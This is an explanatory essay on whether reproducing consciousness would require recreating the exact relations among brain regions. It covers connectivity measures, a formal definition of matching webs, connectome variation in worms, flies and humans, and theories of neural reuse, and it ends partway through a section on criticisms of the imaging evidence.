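# Whether Reproducing Consciousness Requires Recreating the Exact Relations Among Brain Regions

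## The claim and the terms it uses

Consciousness is having any subjective experience, such as seeing a colour, feeling a stubbed toe or being vaguely bored. Everything that people agree is conscious has a brain, and nobody knows how much of a brain's organisation another system would need to have experiences too. Suppose engineers build a machine that does everything a human brain does, including recognising faces, arguing about films and pulling its hand off a hot stove. But the machine's parts are related to one another differently from the brain's regions. Five components do the job of one brain region, and some components exchange signals even though the matching brain regions do not. Would the machine be conscious?

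One argument starts from the ideas in neuroscience that the same brain regions serve many different tasks and that regions depend on one another so heavily that none does its work alone. If that is how brains produce experience, the reasoning goes, then experience belongs to the whole web of relations among the regions, and only a system with the same web could have it. This conclusion is the *necessity claim*. Its meaning depends largely on which relations it refers to, since neuroscientists study several kinds.

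### Regions and connections

A brain region is a stretch of brain tissue that anatomists distinguish from its neighbours by its cells, connections or responses. For example, the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, receives signals that start in the eyes. Another region, the hippocampus, is a curled structure deep in each temporal lobe, and people who lose it on both sides can hardly form new memories of events. Some boundaries are sharp and others are disputed, and published maps of the cortex differ in how many regions they show. Regions are also large. The human brain has tens of billions of neurons and more than 100 trillion points of connection, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, so a description that stops at regions leaves out nearly everything about individual cells.

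Neurons connect mainly at synapses, junctions where one cell, when active, releases a chemical that acts on the next. Long fibres bundled into tracts connect distant regions, and the largest tract joins the two hemispheres. These physical links are called *anatomical connections*.

*Functional connectivity* is a statistical dependence between the activity of two regions. A researcher who scans a resting person and finds that activity in the left and right hand areas of the motor cortex rises and falls together has measured functional connectivity. This finding does not show that either area drives the other, because a third region could be driving both. *Causal connectivity* is the effect that changing the activity of one part has on another. Establishing it requires an intervention, such as stimulating one region with a magnetic pulse through the skull and recording what happens elsewhere.

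These measures can give different results. Two regions with no tract between them can be strongly correlated, and an intact tract can carry much less influence in deep sleep than in wakefulness. "The same relations" could therefore mean the same wiring, the same correlations or the same influences, among regions or among single cells. A *web of relations* is the set of connections and mutual influences among brain regions at a specified level of detail, and a claim about the web has no definite meaning without that level.

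### Experience, function and copying

The usual description of consciousness comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that there is something it is like to be a conscious organism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) and distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do. The performance of the engineers' machine therefore shows only how intelligent it is. Seth avoids the word *sentience* because some writers use it to mean only responsiveness, while others use it to mean experience that feels good or bad. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), treats consciousness and sentience as the same thing, which is the simplest policy when the question is whether a system has any experience at all.

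*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state's causal role determines what kind of state it is, regardless of what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which results from damage to the body and leads to a desire for relief, crying out and nursing the sore place. On this view, any inner state with a similar pattern of causes and effects is pain. *Computational functionalism* adds that the relevant organisation is computational, so running the right computation is enough for consciousness.

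The engineers' machine is not described fully enough to tell whether a functionalist should call it conscious. Functional organisation, as Seth explains the term, includes a system's internal causal structure as well as its inputs and outputs. If the machine only behaves as a brain does, a functionalist need not call it conscious. If every one of its internal states plays the same causal role as some state of the brain, a functionalist should call it conscious. But then its parts cannot be related very differently from the brain's, at least at the level of detail where the functionalist describes the roles. Much of the disagreement over the necessity claim is about that level.

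*Substrate independence* is the claim that a mind could run on a different material if that material kept the right organisation. In his popular essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth suggests that "substrate flexible" is the better phrase even for ordinary computation, because some materials, such as cheese, can't be made into a viable computer.

*Multiple realizability* is the claim that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which uses the hippocampus in humans and very different structures called mushroom bodies in bees, and might one day use implanted chips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more radical version, in which a single brain realises the same mental state through different physical states at different times.

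*The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* defines multiple realizability and substrate independence separately. People often conflate the two, but the difference matters for the necessity claim. If two brains made of ordinary neurons were wired differently and both felt pain, that would be multiple realizability without a change of material. A silicon device that kept every relation found in a human brain would change only the material. Someone who accepts the necessity claim must say that at most one of the two differently wired brains feels anything. The claim doesn't settle whether the silicon device is conscious, so someone who believes in substrate independence could accept the claim.

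A *connectome* is a map of the anatomical connections in all or part of a nervous system. In 1986, researchers published the first connectome of a whole animal, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. A *brain emulation* is a model meant to reproduce a brain's internal causal dynamics, as well as its outward behaviour, at a chosen level of detail. How much detail an emulation needs is unsettled. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on wiring diagrams at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" would mean.

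### What the claim says, and what it does not

Put in one sentence, the necessity claim is this:

> A system without the brain's exact web of relations could not be conscious.

The word "could" makes the claim strong because it then covers every system that the laws of nature permit, including ones that nobody will ever build. A survey of existing brains and machines could therefore refute the claim but never prove it.

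*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) arranges the properties of a system in a series: its complete physical state, its coupling to its environment, its biological functions, its intrinsic causal structure, its computation and its behaviour. Each property fixes the next, but not the one before it, so two systems can behave alike and compute differently, or compute alike with different causal structures. The necessity claim belongs at the level of causal structure, which is the pattern in which parts constrain one another, regardless of the physical means by which they do it. The claim allows unusually few systems to be conscious, because it requires one particular pattern. Theories that tie consciousness to electromagnetic fields or quantum processes also narrow the class of possible conscious systems, but, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out, they do not restrict it to biological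 brains.

The converse claim is that these relations are *sufficient*, so that reproducing them would reproduce consciousness. Enthusiasts for brain uploading tend to rely on this claim, which can be false even if the necessity claim is true. In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum objects to uploading because a connectome, or wiring diagram of the brain, omits serotonin, dopamine and the other chemicals that change how neurons behave, and these plainly affect how people feel. If he is right, copying the wiring diagram is not enough, but it does not follow that every connection in it is necessary.

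Neuroscience has its own version of this distinction. A neural correlate of consciousness is the brain activity that goes with an experience. In 1994 Francis Crick described it using "if and only if", as though the activity were both necessary and sufficient. The philosopher David Chalmers later proposed the definition that most of the field now follows, in which a correlate is a minimal neural system with a state that is sufficient for the experience. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, gives the reasons for dropping necessity. Requiring it would rule out by definition artificial systems with experiences, silicon prostheses that preserve consciousness, and different groups of neurons that produce the same experience in one brain. It would also be hard to reconcile with patients who regain an experience after a lesion. Fink thinks the weaker definition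 has a drawback, because the absence of a merely sufficient condition can never show that a patient feels nothing. Under this definition, even a successful search for correlates would not settle whether the necessity claim is true.

Another view is that consciousness requires living tissue, or at least life of some kind. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* gives one version, the "biological requirement", which holds that being conscious requires having biological states, at least as a matter of natural law. An octopus could meet this requirement with relations quite unlike those in a human brain, while a silicon device that kept all the human relations would fail it. Some defenders of biology go beyond this requirement and appeal to the intrinsic nature of carbon, an objection that, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) observes, does not depend on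 structure. Emphasizing the brain's causal powers does not commit anyone to requiring neurons. John Searle, often read as restricting minds to brains, said in Closer to Truth that he saw no obstacle in principle to a conscious machine, provided its builders knew what causes consciousness in humans and could reproduce those causes in another system.

The mildest related view, which is easy to accept, is that engineers need to recreate the exact relations among brain regions *in practice*, because nobody knows another way to reproduce consciousness. Similarly, someone copying a page in a language he cannot read should copy the smudges too, because he cannot tell which marks are letters, but this does not show that the smudges mean anything. Much brain-inspired work copies the brain for practical reasons like this. In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024)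 recommend the brain's mechanisms as a benchmark for artificial consciousness because they expect this strategy to be more productive, and they explicitly do not claim that those mechanisms are necessary.

### Reproducing what, exactly?

"Reproducing consciousness" in the title question could mean at least four things. The first is producing any experience at all, however dim or alien. The second is producing human experience, with its usual mix of senses, moods and inner speech. The third is narrower and involves reproducing a particular experience, such as the look of oxblood red, one of Fink's examples. The fourth and most demanding is reproducing a particular person's mind, including their memories and character.

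Authors who discuss artificial consciousness often separate some of these. Farisco and colleagues rule out replicating human consciousness with present AI but not, in principle, creating an artificial kind profoundly different from it. Fink distinguishes the correlate of a single experience from the correlates of increasingly broad types (red experiences, colour experiences, sensory experiences) and from whatever separates all conscious activity from non-conscious activity. Mandelbaum asks whether a connectome would reproduce a broad range of someone's psychological features and, separately, whether it would preserve that person's identity.

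The necessity claim is weakest when applied to experience of any kind. It then implies that no other arrangement of parts could produce any feeling, so a single conscious animal with a differently organised brain would refute it. The claim is easier to believe for human-like experience, because a system would have to match much more structure. A particular experience can require even more, but not always. If fish feel pain, for example, then pain does not require human-like experience.

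The claim is strongest when applied to a particular person's mind. One woman's memories presumably differ from her neighbour's because of fine details in how her neurons connect and influence one another, and a system with the neighbour's details would have the neighbour's memories. Even so, requiring exact relations is too strict, because her own connections change as she learns and ages, and nobody concludes that she has ceased to exist. The idea that recreating these relations would be enough also seems weaker here than in any other case. Catherine Liang, another of the researchers the McGovern Institute consulted, worries about a process that merely copies a consciousness while the original person dies, and a more exact copy would not remove that worry.

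### Who supplies the parts of the argument

The necessity claim appears to have no standard statement. Its parts come from different authors, most of whom were writing about something else, so it would be unfair to credit any one of them with the whole claim.

The neuroscience comes largely from Michael Anderson and Luiz Pessoa. Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, developed the theory of *neural reuse*, according to which circuits that evolved for one purpose take on others, often without losing the first. *More Thumbs Than Rules* presents his version as an alternative both to strict localisation, which gives each function its own place, and to holism about the brain. His version therefore doesn't support the claim that everything in the brain depends on everything else. Pessoa, a neuroscientist, has argued that regions work in large, overlapping networks, so labels such as "emotional"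 and "cognitive" don't fit single regions well. Both are theories of how brains are organised, not of which systems could be conscious.

The philosopher Rosa Cao comes closer in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). She argues that the brain's functions are so complex and so entangled with its metabolism that few other physical systems could perform them, and she cites Anderson's review as evidence that brain parts do not each have a single function of their own. But her question is whether other systems could share the brain's functional organisation, and in a note she explicitly sets aside the question of conscious experience. Farisco and colleagues add the example "like consciousness" themselves when they summarise her argument about complex integrated functions.

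On their reading of integrated information theory, a machine that works just as a conscious person does has experiences only if it also shares the human architecture. This is the sentence that sounds most like the necessity claim. But by "human architecture" they mean a re-entrant one, in which signals loop back to where they came from. Many different webs have such loops. They also say the theory allows for consciousness in other systems.

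Seth holds that it is difficult, and likely impossible, to separate what brains do from what they are, so that no silicon part could perfectly replace a neuron. This would bring him near the necessity claim if perfect replacement were the only route to a conscious machine, but he does not think it is. In the longer paper, he says he does not intend to show that a conscious artefact is impossible, only that it may have to be closer to a living system than a conventional digital computer is.

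Godfrey-Smith likewise expects that a conscious machine would have to be set up in "a fairly brain-like way". But he is looking for a kind of activity, which combines cell-to-cell signalling with large, diffuse rhythms that spread across the whole system, along with something like a point of view. He finds such rhythms in flies, whose brains have around 200,000 neurons and no cortex. The necessity claim is about the layout of the parts, and he thinks animals have had many options for how those are arranged.

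## What would count as the same web of relations

The word "exact" in the necessity claim needs a tolerance as well as a level of detail. The tolerance is how far two webs can differ and still count as the same. With the finest detail and no tolerance, the claim implies that at most one person in the world is conscious, but almost any machine would meet the requirement if the detail were coarse and the tolerance generous.

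### Levels of detail

The coarsest description in common use lists brain regions and the fibre tracts between them. Nearly everyone has the same major tracts, so healthy adults' brains look much alike at this level. A finer description replaces regions with *cell types*, groups of neurons with similar shapes and similar connections. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) sorted 131,811 neurons of a fruit fly's brain into 8,453 types, an average of about sixteen per type.

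A still finer description treats every neuron as a separate part and records which neurons form synapses with which. It can also include the strength of each connection. Two neurons may share one synapse or fifty, so researchers often use the number of synapses to estimate strength. This is only a rough guide, because strength also depends on molecules such as the receptors at each synapse. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to model whole brains, points out that electron microscopes reveal very little about receptors, transmitters, or the ion channels that affect how easily a neuron fires.

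Some signals bypass synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids) and substances such as dopamine into the surrounding fluid, where they can act on any cell that has the right receptor. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) made a separate map of the worm's neuropeptide signals in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. Two worms with identical synapses could therefore have different webs of relations, for example if one lacked a receptor that the other had.

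Two brains with the same wiring and chemistry could still be doing different things at a given moment. A sensible version of the claim would require the same dynamics, meaning the same rules for how activity at one moment leads to activity at the next. It would not require the same activity from second to second, because nobody's brain repeats itself. Nobody can currently check whether two brains have the same dynamics at the level of single cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method yet records individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire, from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once.

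These levels can't be ranked in a single order from least to most detailed. A complete list of synapses determines which regions connect to which, but not the neuropeptides or the activity. A defender of the necessity claim also can't adopt a level from research on brain emulation, because researchers there haven't settled on one either. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report.

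### A definition of sameness

Once someone has chosen a level, sameness has a precise definition. Treat a web as a set of parts with a number w(i,j) for every ordered pair of parts. The number is the strength of the connection from part i to part j, and it is zero if there is no connection. A second web has its own parts and its own strengths, w′. The two webs match exactly if there is a one-to-one mapping f, which pairs every part of one web with exactly one part of the other, such that for every i and j

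> w(i,j) = w′(f(i), f(j)).

Mathematicians call such a mapping an *isomorphism*. It doesn't depend on what the parts are called, where they are or what they are made of, so a silicon device could have the same web of relations as a brain. The strengths can represent anatomical, functional or causal connectivity.

Exact equality is a harsh requirement for anything that grows, so a defender of the necessity claim will probably want a tolerance, ε. Two webs match within ε if there is a one-to-one mapping under which no pair of corresponding strengths differs by more than ε:

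> |w(i,j) − w′(f(i), f(j))| ≤ ε.

*Coarse-graining*, or grouping parts into larger blocks, also relaxes the requirement. The strength of the connection from one block to another is the sum of the strengths of all connections from parts in the first to parts in the second. Two webs match under a grouping if the connections between their blocks match, even if the connections inside the blocks differ.

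Suppose four regions, A, B, C and D, are connected by four one-way links. A sends signals to B with strength 3, B to C with strength 2, C to D with strength 3, and D back to A with strength 1. An engineer builds a copy from parts P, Q, R and S, in which R sends signals to P with strength 3, P to S with strength 2, S to Q with strength 3, and Q to R with strength 1. The copy matches exactly, even though the two lists look different, because every strength agrees when f takes A to R, B to P, C to S and D to Q.

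In another copy, the link from B goes to D instead of C. No mapping can make this copy match the original, because every region of the original receives exactly one link, whereas in the copy C receives none and D receives two. The difference disappears if A and B are grouped into one block and C and D into another, as the table shows.

| Connection | Original | Copy with one changed link |
|---|---|---|
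| A to B | 3 | 3 |
| B to C | 2 | 0 |
| B to D | 0 | 2 |
| C to D | 3 | 3 |
| D to A | 1 | 1 |
| Within block AB | 3 | 3 |
| Block AB to block CD | 2 | 2 |
| Within block CD | 3 | 3 |
| Block CD to block AB | 1 | 1 |

This result depends on the grouping. If A and D form one block and B and C form the other, the original has a strength of 2 within block BC and the copy has 0, so they no longer match. Anyone who says two webs are the same "at a coarser level" therefore has to say which grouping they mean.

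The tolerance must be chosen with the same care. The changed copy matches the original within a tolerance of 2, because the only differences are that one link of strength 2 has disappeared and another has appeared. A tolerance of 3 would be useless, since four regions with no links would also match the original. Small differences can also add up. Web X can match web Y within ε, and Y can match Z within ε, while X and Z differ by as much as 2ε. A long enough series of small changes could lead from a human brain to almost anything, so a defender would have to compare every candidate with a fixed reference web.

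### How much brains of one species differ

If any two animals have the same wiring, they are probably *C. elegans* roundworms, whose few neurons are so consistent from worm to worm that researchers have named every one. The mapping f is therefore known in advance, and only the connection strengths need to be compared. *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2021) compared them in eight genetically identical worms raised under the same conditions. The youngest had just hatched and two were adults.

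About 43% of the connections between the worms' cells varied from one animal to another with no consistent trend. These variable connections were mostly weak. In adults they averaged 1.4 synapses, against 6.6 for the connections that kept their relative strength from birth to adulthood, so they made up only 16% of all synapses. The researchers checked whether they had mistaken cells that were merely close together for connected ones, and concluded that this did not explain the variation. The 43% is best taken as an estimate, since it comes from two adults and six younger animals of various ages, but it would have to be very wrong for any two of these worms to match exactly.

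The same study found that the worms also had much in common. The shapes and positions of their nerve fibres were largely in place at hatching, and fibres that touched then still touched in adulthood. Connections among interneurons, the cells between the sensory and motor neurons, were unusually stable. But the number of synapses rose from about 1,300 at hatching to about 8,000 in adults. If sameness means having the same synapses, even a single worm does not keep the same web of relations throughout its life.

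Fruit flies have far more neurons, most without individual names, so Schlegel and colleagues compared connections between cell types. They used maps of one female's whole brain and about half of another's, which gave them three hemispheres. Of the connections in the half-brain, 53% also appeared in the other fly. The two sides of the whole brain agreed only slightly better, at about 60%.

Here too, the connections that failed to recur were mostly weak. A connection with a single synapse in the half-brain had a 16% chance of recurring in both hemispheres of the other fly. Connections with more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time. They made up only 16% of all connections but contained around 79% of the synapses. The researchers conclude that "over 50% of the connectome graph is a snowflake", meaning unique to one brain, but that the core of the map is representative of the species.

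Strong connections recur, but not with the same strength. Connections with 30 synapses in the half-brain had 29 on average in the other fly, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13, and one in twenty had only one or two. Some of this variation is error, because software misses some synapses and detects others that aren't there. The team estimated that such errors alone could account for differences of up to 30%. Other differences are too large to explain this way. One neuron that carries signals from the brain towards the nerve cord receives 34 synapses from a particular partner on the right side of the brain and none on the left. If a neuron has to correspond to its twin on the opposite side, the two halves of this fly's brain don't match at any tolerance below 34 synapses.

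In some parts of the fly brain, the two flies can't have the same web of relations at the level of single neurons because they have different numbers of neurons. One example is the Kenyon cells, which are neurons of the mushroom body, a structure insects use to learn about smells. The fly with the whole-brain map had 2,597 Kenyon cells on the right and 2,580 on the left, while the other fly had 1,917 in its one mapped hemisphere. These sets can't be matched one to one, however similar their wiring.

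Even so, the larger mushroom body seems to do much the same job. The surplus is greatest in one type of Kenyon cell, which is nearly twice as numerous in the first fly. In that fly, each cell of this type receives input from fewer than six kinds of smell-carrying neurons, compared with nearly nine in the other fly. As a result, the type accounts for the same share of the Kenyon cells' synapses in both flies, and the balance between excitation and inhibition is similar. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that a protein shortage during the larval stage may have produced the extra cells. The cell-to-cell wiring differs a great deal between these two flies, but some relations between whole cell types hardly differ.

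All these maps came from females. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, maps more than 166,000 neurons in a male's brain and nerve cord. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) expect that complete maps of two flies will let researchers begin to see how individuals vary. Most cell types occur in both sexes. The published abstract of the male study lists 8,069 types that look alike in males and females, 138 that occur in both sexes but differ in form, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females.

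Small differences in cell types lead to larger differences in wiring. In the 2025 preprint of the same study, Berg and colleagues estimated that 6.3% of connections between cell types in the male's central brain, and 1.3% in the female's, differ by sex. About 18% of the male's central brain neurons are involved in these differences, directly or through their partners. Both sexes have a type of neuron that responds to courtship song. In females, it drives neurons that open the genital plate when the female is receptive. Males lack those neurons, and their song-responsive neurons connect to cells that promote courtship and aggression.

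The percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted as a difference. Ignoring weak connections cut the number they compared from 3.74 million to 721,000. They also set aside about 72,000 apparent differences between cell types that look alike in both sexes, because most of those they checked came from errors in the maps or inconsistent definitions of the types. Berg and colleagues doubt that anyone could find real biological differences by comparing two raw wiring maps directly, and recommend comparing cell types instead. For practical purposes, then, specialists in fly wiring have already stopped requiring an exact match at the level of synapses to call two wiring maps the same.

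Nobody has mapped two whole human brains synapse by synapse, but researchers can use scans to measure functional connectivity, the correlation between activity in different brain regions. In *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015) tested whether a person's pattern of connectivity identifies them, using scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large American imaging study. For each person and session, they made a table of the correlations between every pair of regions. A computer then matched a person's table from one session to the most similar table from another. Among 126 healthy young adults, it picked the right person up to 99% of the time, according to Scientific American's *"Brainprints" Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd*. *Characterizing changes to individual-specific brain signature with age* reports 93% accuracy when the comparison used the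 whole brain rather than the most distinctive networks.

These individual differences are spread across many functional connections. In *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome*, Byrge and Kennedy (2019) could identify people from as few as 40 of the 64,620 functional connections between pairs of 360 regions. No particular connections or networks were necessary, since even small random samples worked. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* extends the result to 483 people aged 18 to 89, and the connections that made a person recognisable differed from one person to the next.

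But fingerprinting can work even when the differences are small, just as people can tell faces apart although nearly all faces have the same layout. In *The Healthy Brain Network Serial Scanning Initiative*, the tables of two different people had an average correlation of 0.445, so much of the pattern is common to everyone. Two tables from the same person on different occasions had an average correlation of 0.599, which is still far from 1. Some of the shortfall is noise in the scans, and some is presumably a real change in what the brain was doing. Nobody has ever observed a person with exactly the same functional connectivity on two occasions.

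### What the claim can still require

Differences among people can refute the necessity claim, whereas differences among worms or flies cannot do so by themselves, because it's an open question whether those animals have any experiences. The evidence that people differ in their synapses is indirect, but it would be very surprising if human brains, with tens of billions of neurons and decades of learning, matched more closely than the brains of genetically identical worms. Since all these people are conscious, no particular synapse-level web is necessary for consciousness. To reject this conclusion, a defender would have to doubt that other people are conscious, or make the claim about one particular person's mind rather than consciousness in general.

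The argument also exposes a problem with the phrase "the brain's exact web". Synaptic connections differ from person to person and change with age, so there is no single exact web that all brains share. To say something true of all brains, the defender has to name a coarser pattern.

The natural reply is that the claim was always about a coarser pattern that human brains share. They have the same major regions and tracts, and probably many of the same cell types connected to roughly the same partners. On this view, individual brains differ only in how they fill in the details of that pattern. The animal evidence supports the reply to some extent, since the fly's strong connections recur from brain to brain, as do the worm's connections among interneurons. Individual variation therefore doesn't rule out that a shared pattern of this kind is necessary for consciousness.

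Nobody has yet specified the "species-typical pattern", though. To do so, researchers would need comparable maps of many people known to be conscious, including both sexes and a wide range of ages. They would then look for the most detailed description on which all the maps agree within a stated tolerance. Work on flies shows how this might go and where it could go wrong. Schlegel and colleagues define a cell type as a group of neurons that are each more similar to neurons in another brain than to any other neuron in their own. Because this method looks for what brains have in common, it is unsurprising that the resulting types recur. It is more impressive that they cover 96.4% of the neurons in the fly's brain, since the definition doesn't guarantee that. Still, about a third of the types that earlier researchers had proposed from a single hemisphere could not be found reliably in a second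 fly, so researchers should be wary of inferring a species-typical pattern from one brain.

A complete description of what people's brains share would still include many features that consciousness probably doesn't need. Every healthy human brain has a circuit that narrows the pupils in bright light, for example, but hardly anyone thinks this circuit is necessary for having experiences. To find the part of the pattern that matters, researchers need cases where injury, unusual development or deliberate intervention has removed or altered some of it and left the rest the same. If people lack a shared feature and are still conscious, that feature isn't necessary. Weak connections need the same kind of test. They vary a great deal, which suggests that no single one is essential, but Schlegel and colleagues caution that connections below their threshold might still contribute significantly to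 brain function.

The defender also has to choose the grouping and the tolerance before looking at the hard cases. Otherwise, the defender can always accommodate a conscious creature with the wrong wiring by merging a few more parts until the creature fits. At the limit, the whole brain becomes a single block, and only the total strength of its connections is left to compare. An independent reason for choosing one level could come from a theory of consciousness that picks out certain relations, or from experiments in which consciousness depends on relations at that level and isn't affected by finer changes.

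A coarser pattern is a problem for the defender because more machines would match it. If sixteen neurons can be grouped into one cell type, then the five components that do the work of one brain region in the engineers' machine can be grouped into one part. This removes the mismatch in numbers that made the machine seem to fail the test. The extra signals between components may still be a problem, unless the corresponding brain regions fall within the same block or the signals are weak enough to be within the tolerance.

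## Neural reuse and dense interdependence

Many neuroscientists doubt that each brain region does one job and does it mostly alone. If they are right, it is harder to decide which parts of a brain belong in one block. The ideas that regions serve many tasks and that they depend on one another often appear together, but neither implies the other. A region could serve many tasks and work the same way in each, as a cook's knife does in different recipes. Regions could also have only one job but be unable to do it without each other, like the stones of an arch.

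### Reuse instead of dedicated modules

Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe that textbooks long treated as a centre for language, is also active when people prepare a movement, imitate an action or listen to music. The fusiform face area, named for its response to faces, also responds to cars and birds. In *Neural reuse* (2010), Anderson argues that it is normal for a region to have several functions. He thinks evolution often favours giving an existing circuit an extra function over building a new circuit, an idea he calls the *massive redeployment hypothesis*.

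Anderson argues against *anatomical modularity*, the idea that each mental function has its own small piece of brain. He objects less to *functional modularity*, the idea that the mind consists of systems that can change separately, wherever in the brain they are. The philosopher Peter Carruthers had compared such systems to the components of a hi-fi, since someone can replace the speakers and keep the tape deck. Anderson thinks the brain may be more like a boom box whose radio and tape player share chips, so a new chip that improves the radio might also change how tapes sound.

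Anderson separates two things that people call functions, using terms from the philosopher Vincent Bergeron. A circuit's *working* is the single, fairly simple operation it performs, and its *uses* are the tasks that operation serves. This distinction lets him say that a region with many jobs still has a function.

Anderson's best example involves fingers and numbers. Electrical stimulation of one site in the left angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, disrupted both arithmetic and people's awareness of their own fingers. Magnetic pulses over the same region disrupted finger awareness and the ability to compare numbers. Anderson and his colleague Marcie Penner-Wilger suggest that a circuit there provides an ordered row of slots, each of which can hold a value. The row of slots would be the circuit's working, and tracking fingers and handling numbers would be two of its uses. Anderson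 admits that such examples are provisional, because identifying a working takes a lot of testing.

The distinction also separates reuse from learning by rewiring, which changes a circuit's working. In reuse, the working stays the same and the circuit gains a use by combining with different circuits. If the same circuits serve language, memory and movement, the differences between these abilities must come largely from how the circuits combine. Anderson therefore wants researchers to study the "complex and context-dependent web of relations" between circuits and the larger systems that use their output.

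### What the imaging studies found

Anderson derives three predictions from his hypothesis. A typical brain region should take part in many kinds of task. Regions that evolved early should have more uses than recent ones, because they have been available for longer. Abilities that appeared recently should draw on more widely scattered regions than older abilities do, because the circuits useful for a new ability could be anywhere in the brain by the time it appears.

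To test the first of these, he used a database of experiments with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Each experiment compared a task with a control task. For example, if people read words in one task and look at meaningless shapes in the other, subtracting the second scan from the first should remove the activity that comes from seeing something and leave the activity that comes from reading.

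He selected 1,469 experiments in eleven domains: vision, hearing, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory, reasoning, and the performance, inhibition and observation of actions. When he divided the cortex into 66 large regions, the average region was active in about nine of the eleven domains. When he divided it into 998 small regions, 968 were active in at least one experiment. These were active in 4.3 domains on average, and nearly 92% of them were active in two or more. Regions for perception and action were the most widely shared, but of the 196 small regions that no perception or action task had activated, 73% were active in at least two other domains.

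A single experiment was enough to add a domain to a region's list, so the figure of nine domains is less impressive than it sounds. A region active in a hundred language experiments and one emotion experiment would count as serving both. The experiments reported 10,701 usable activations, or about 160 for each large region. The drop from nine domains to four may have occurred because the large regions contain several smaller, more specialised ones, or because the small regions, with only about eleven activations each, had fewer chances to show up in an experiment. Either way, a cortex made of regions that each served one domain should not have produced these results, unless the scans or the domain labels were badly wrong.

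The evidence that older regions are reused more is weaker. Neuroscientists don't agree on which parts of the cortex are oldest, so Anderson assumed, as a deliberate oversimplification, that areas at the back are older than areas at the front. Regions further forward tended to be activated by fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.41. In the larger set of experiments, the correlation between a region's position and its number of domains was −0.31. Position therefore accounted for about 17% and 10% of the variation, respectively. Anderson points out that the traditional view predicts the opposite pattern, if any, because it treats the visual areas at the back as especially specialised. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that age explains the pattern. In a commentary published with Anderson's article, Oscar Vilarroya calls the assumption about age highly contentious and adds that evolution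 is too full of surprises for greater reuse of older areas to be a law.

Language was indeed the most widely scattered of the eight domains Anderson compared, followed by reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention. But only seven of the 28 pairs of domains differed significantly, and all seven involved language or attention. Language tasks may also be scattered because they combine many operations, such as recognising sounds, retrieving meanings and planning speech, regardless of when language evolved.

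Anderson thinks the scatter is also evidence about workings. Long connections take a lot of resources to grow and maintain. If any patch of cortex could learn to do anything, the circuits for language could sit close together and need fewer long connections. They are spread out instead, which suggests that local circuits have fixed abilities and that language has to use the right ones wherever they are.

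He also looked for *co-activation*, which here means that experiments reporting activity in one region also tended to report it in another. For example, language and memory tasks might both activate regions 1, 2, 3 and 4, but region 1 might tend to be active with 2 and region 3 with 4 in language tasks, while region 1 tends to be active with 3 and region 2 with 4 in memory tasks. The two domains would then differ only in how their regions are paired. Anderson found that the domains he studied overlapped heavily in their regions and that each had its own pattern of co-activation. This is probably his most important finding for the web of relations because it suggests that arrangement matters more than location, although co-activation is only a correlation across published results.

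### Reading and the recycling of face areas

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has a related theory, *neuronal recycling*, about abilities that are too recent for evolution to have built circuits for them. People have been reading for only a few thousand years, so reading must take over circuits that already do something similar. Dehaene calls a suitable set of circuits a *neuronal niche*. Skilled readers of different scripts all use roughly the same patch of cortex to recognise written words, and the scripts share some features, such as an average of about three strokes per letter. Both facts make sense if the existing circuits limit what people can learn to read.

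Recycling a brain area for a new skill can displace an older function. Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*, describe an experiment comparing people with different degrees of literacy. In people who could not read, faces produced similar activity on both sides of the brain. In readers, the response to faces was stronger on the right, and the more literate people were, the more reading had encroached on the face-sensitive areas of the left side.

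Anderson's theory of redeployment is mainly about evolution, while Dehaene's theory of recycling is about what happens as a person learns. Anderson also assumes that each circuit has one stable working. Dehaene assumes only that a circuit has a bias, meaning that it is better suited to some tasks than to others, which could also be true of a circuit with several workings. The literacy experiment fits Dehaene's looser assumption better, because reading seems to have competed with face recognition for the same cortex instead of just borrowing it. Neither theory explains how several systems can use the same circuit without getting mixed up. Anderson compared reuse to programs sharing a software component, but the brain has to share the actual circuit, whereas a computer, as he acknowledges, makes a separate copy of the component for each program.

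### Three criticisms of the evidence

A region can be active during a task without being needed for it. Colin Klein, another of the commentators, suggests that activity may simply spread along connections to regions that contribute nothing. Anderson replies by citing experiments that interfere with a region, such as those on fingers and numbers. If disturbing one site disrupts two abilities, it is hard to believe that the site contributed nothing to either. But these experiments cover few sites, whereas the average of nine domains covers the whole cortex. There is good evidence that some regions are needed for several abilities, but much weaker evidence that a typical region is.

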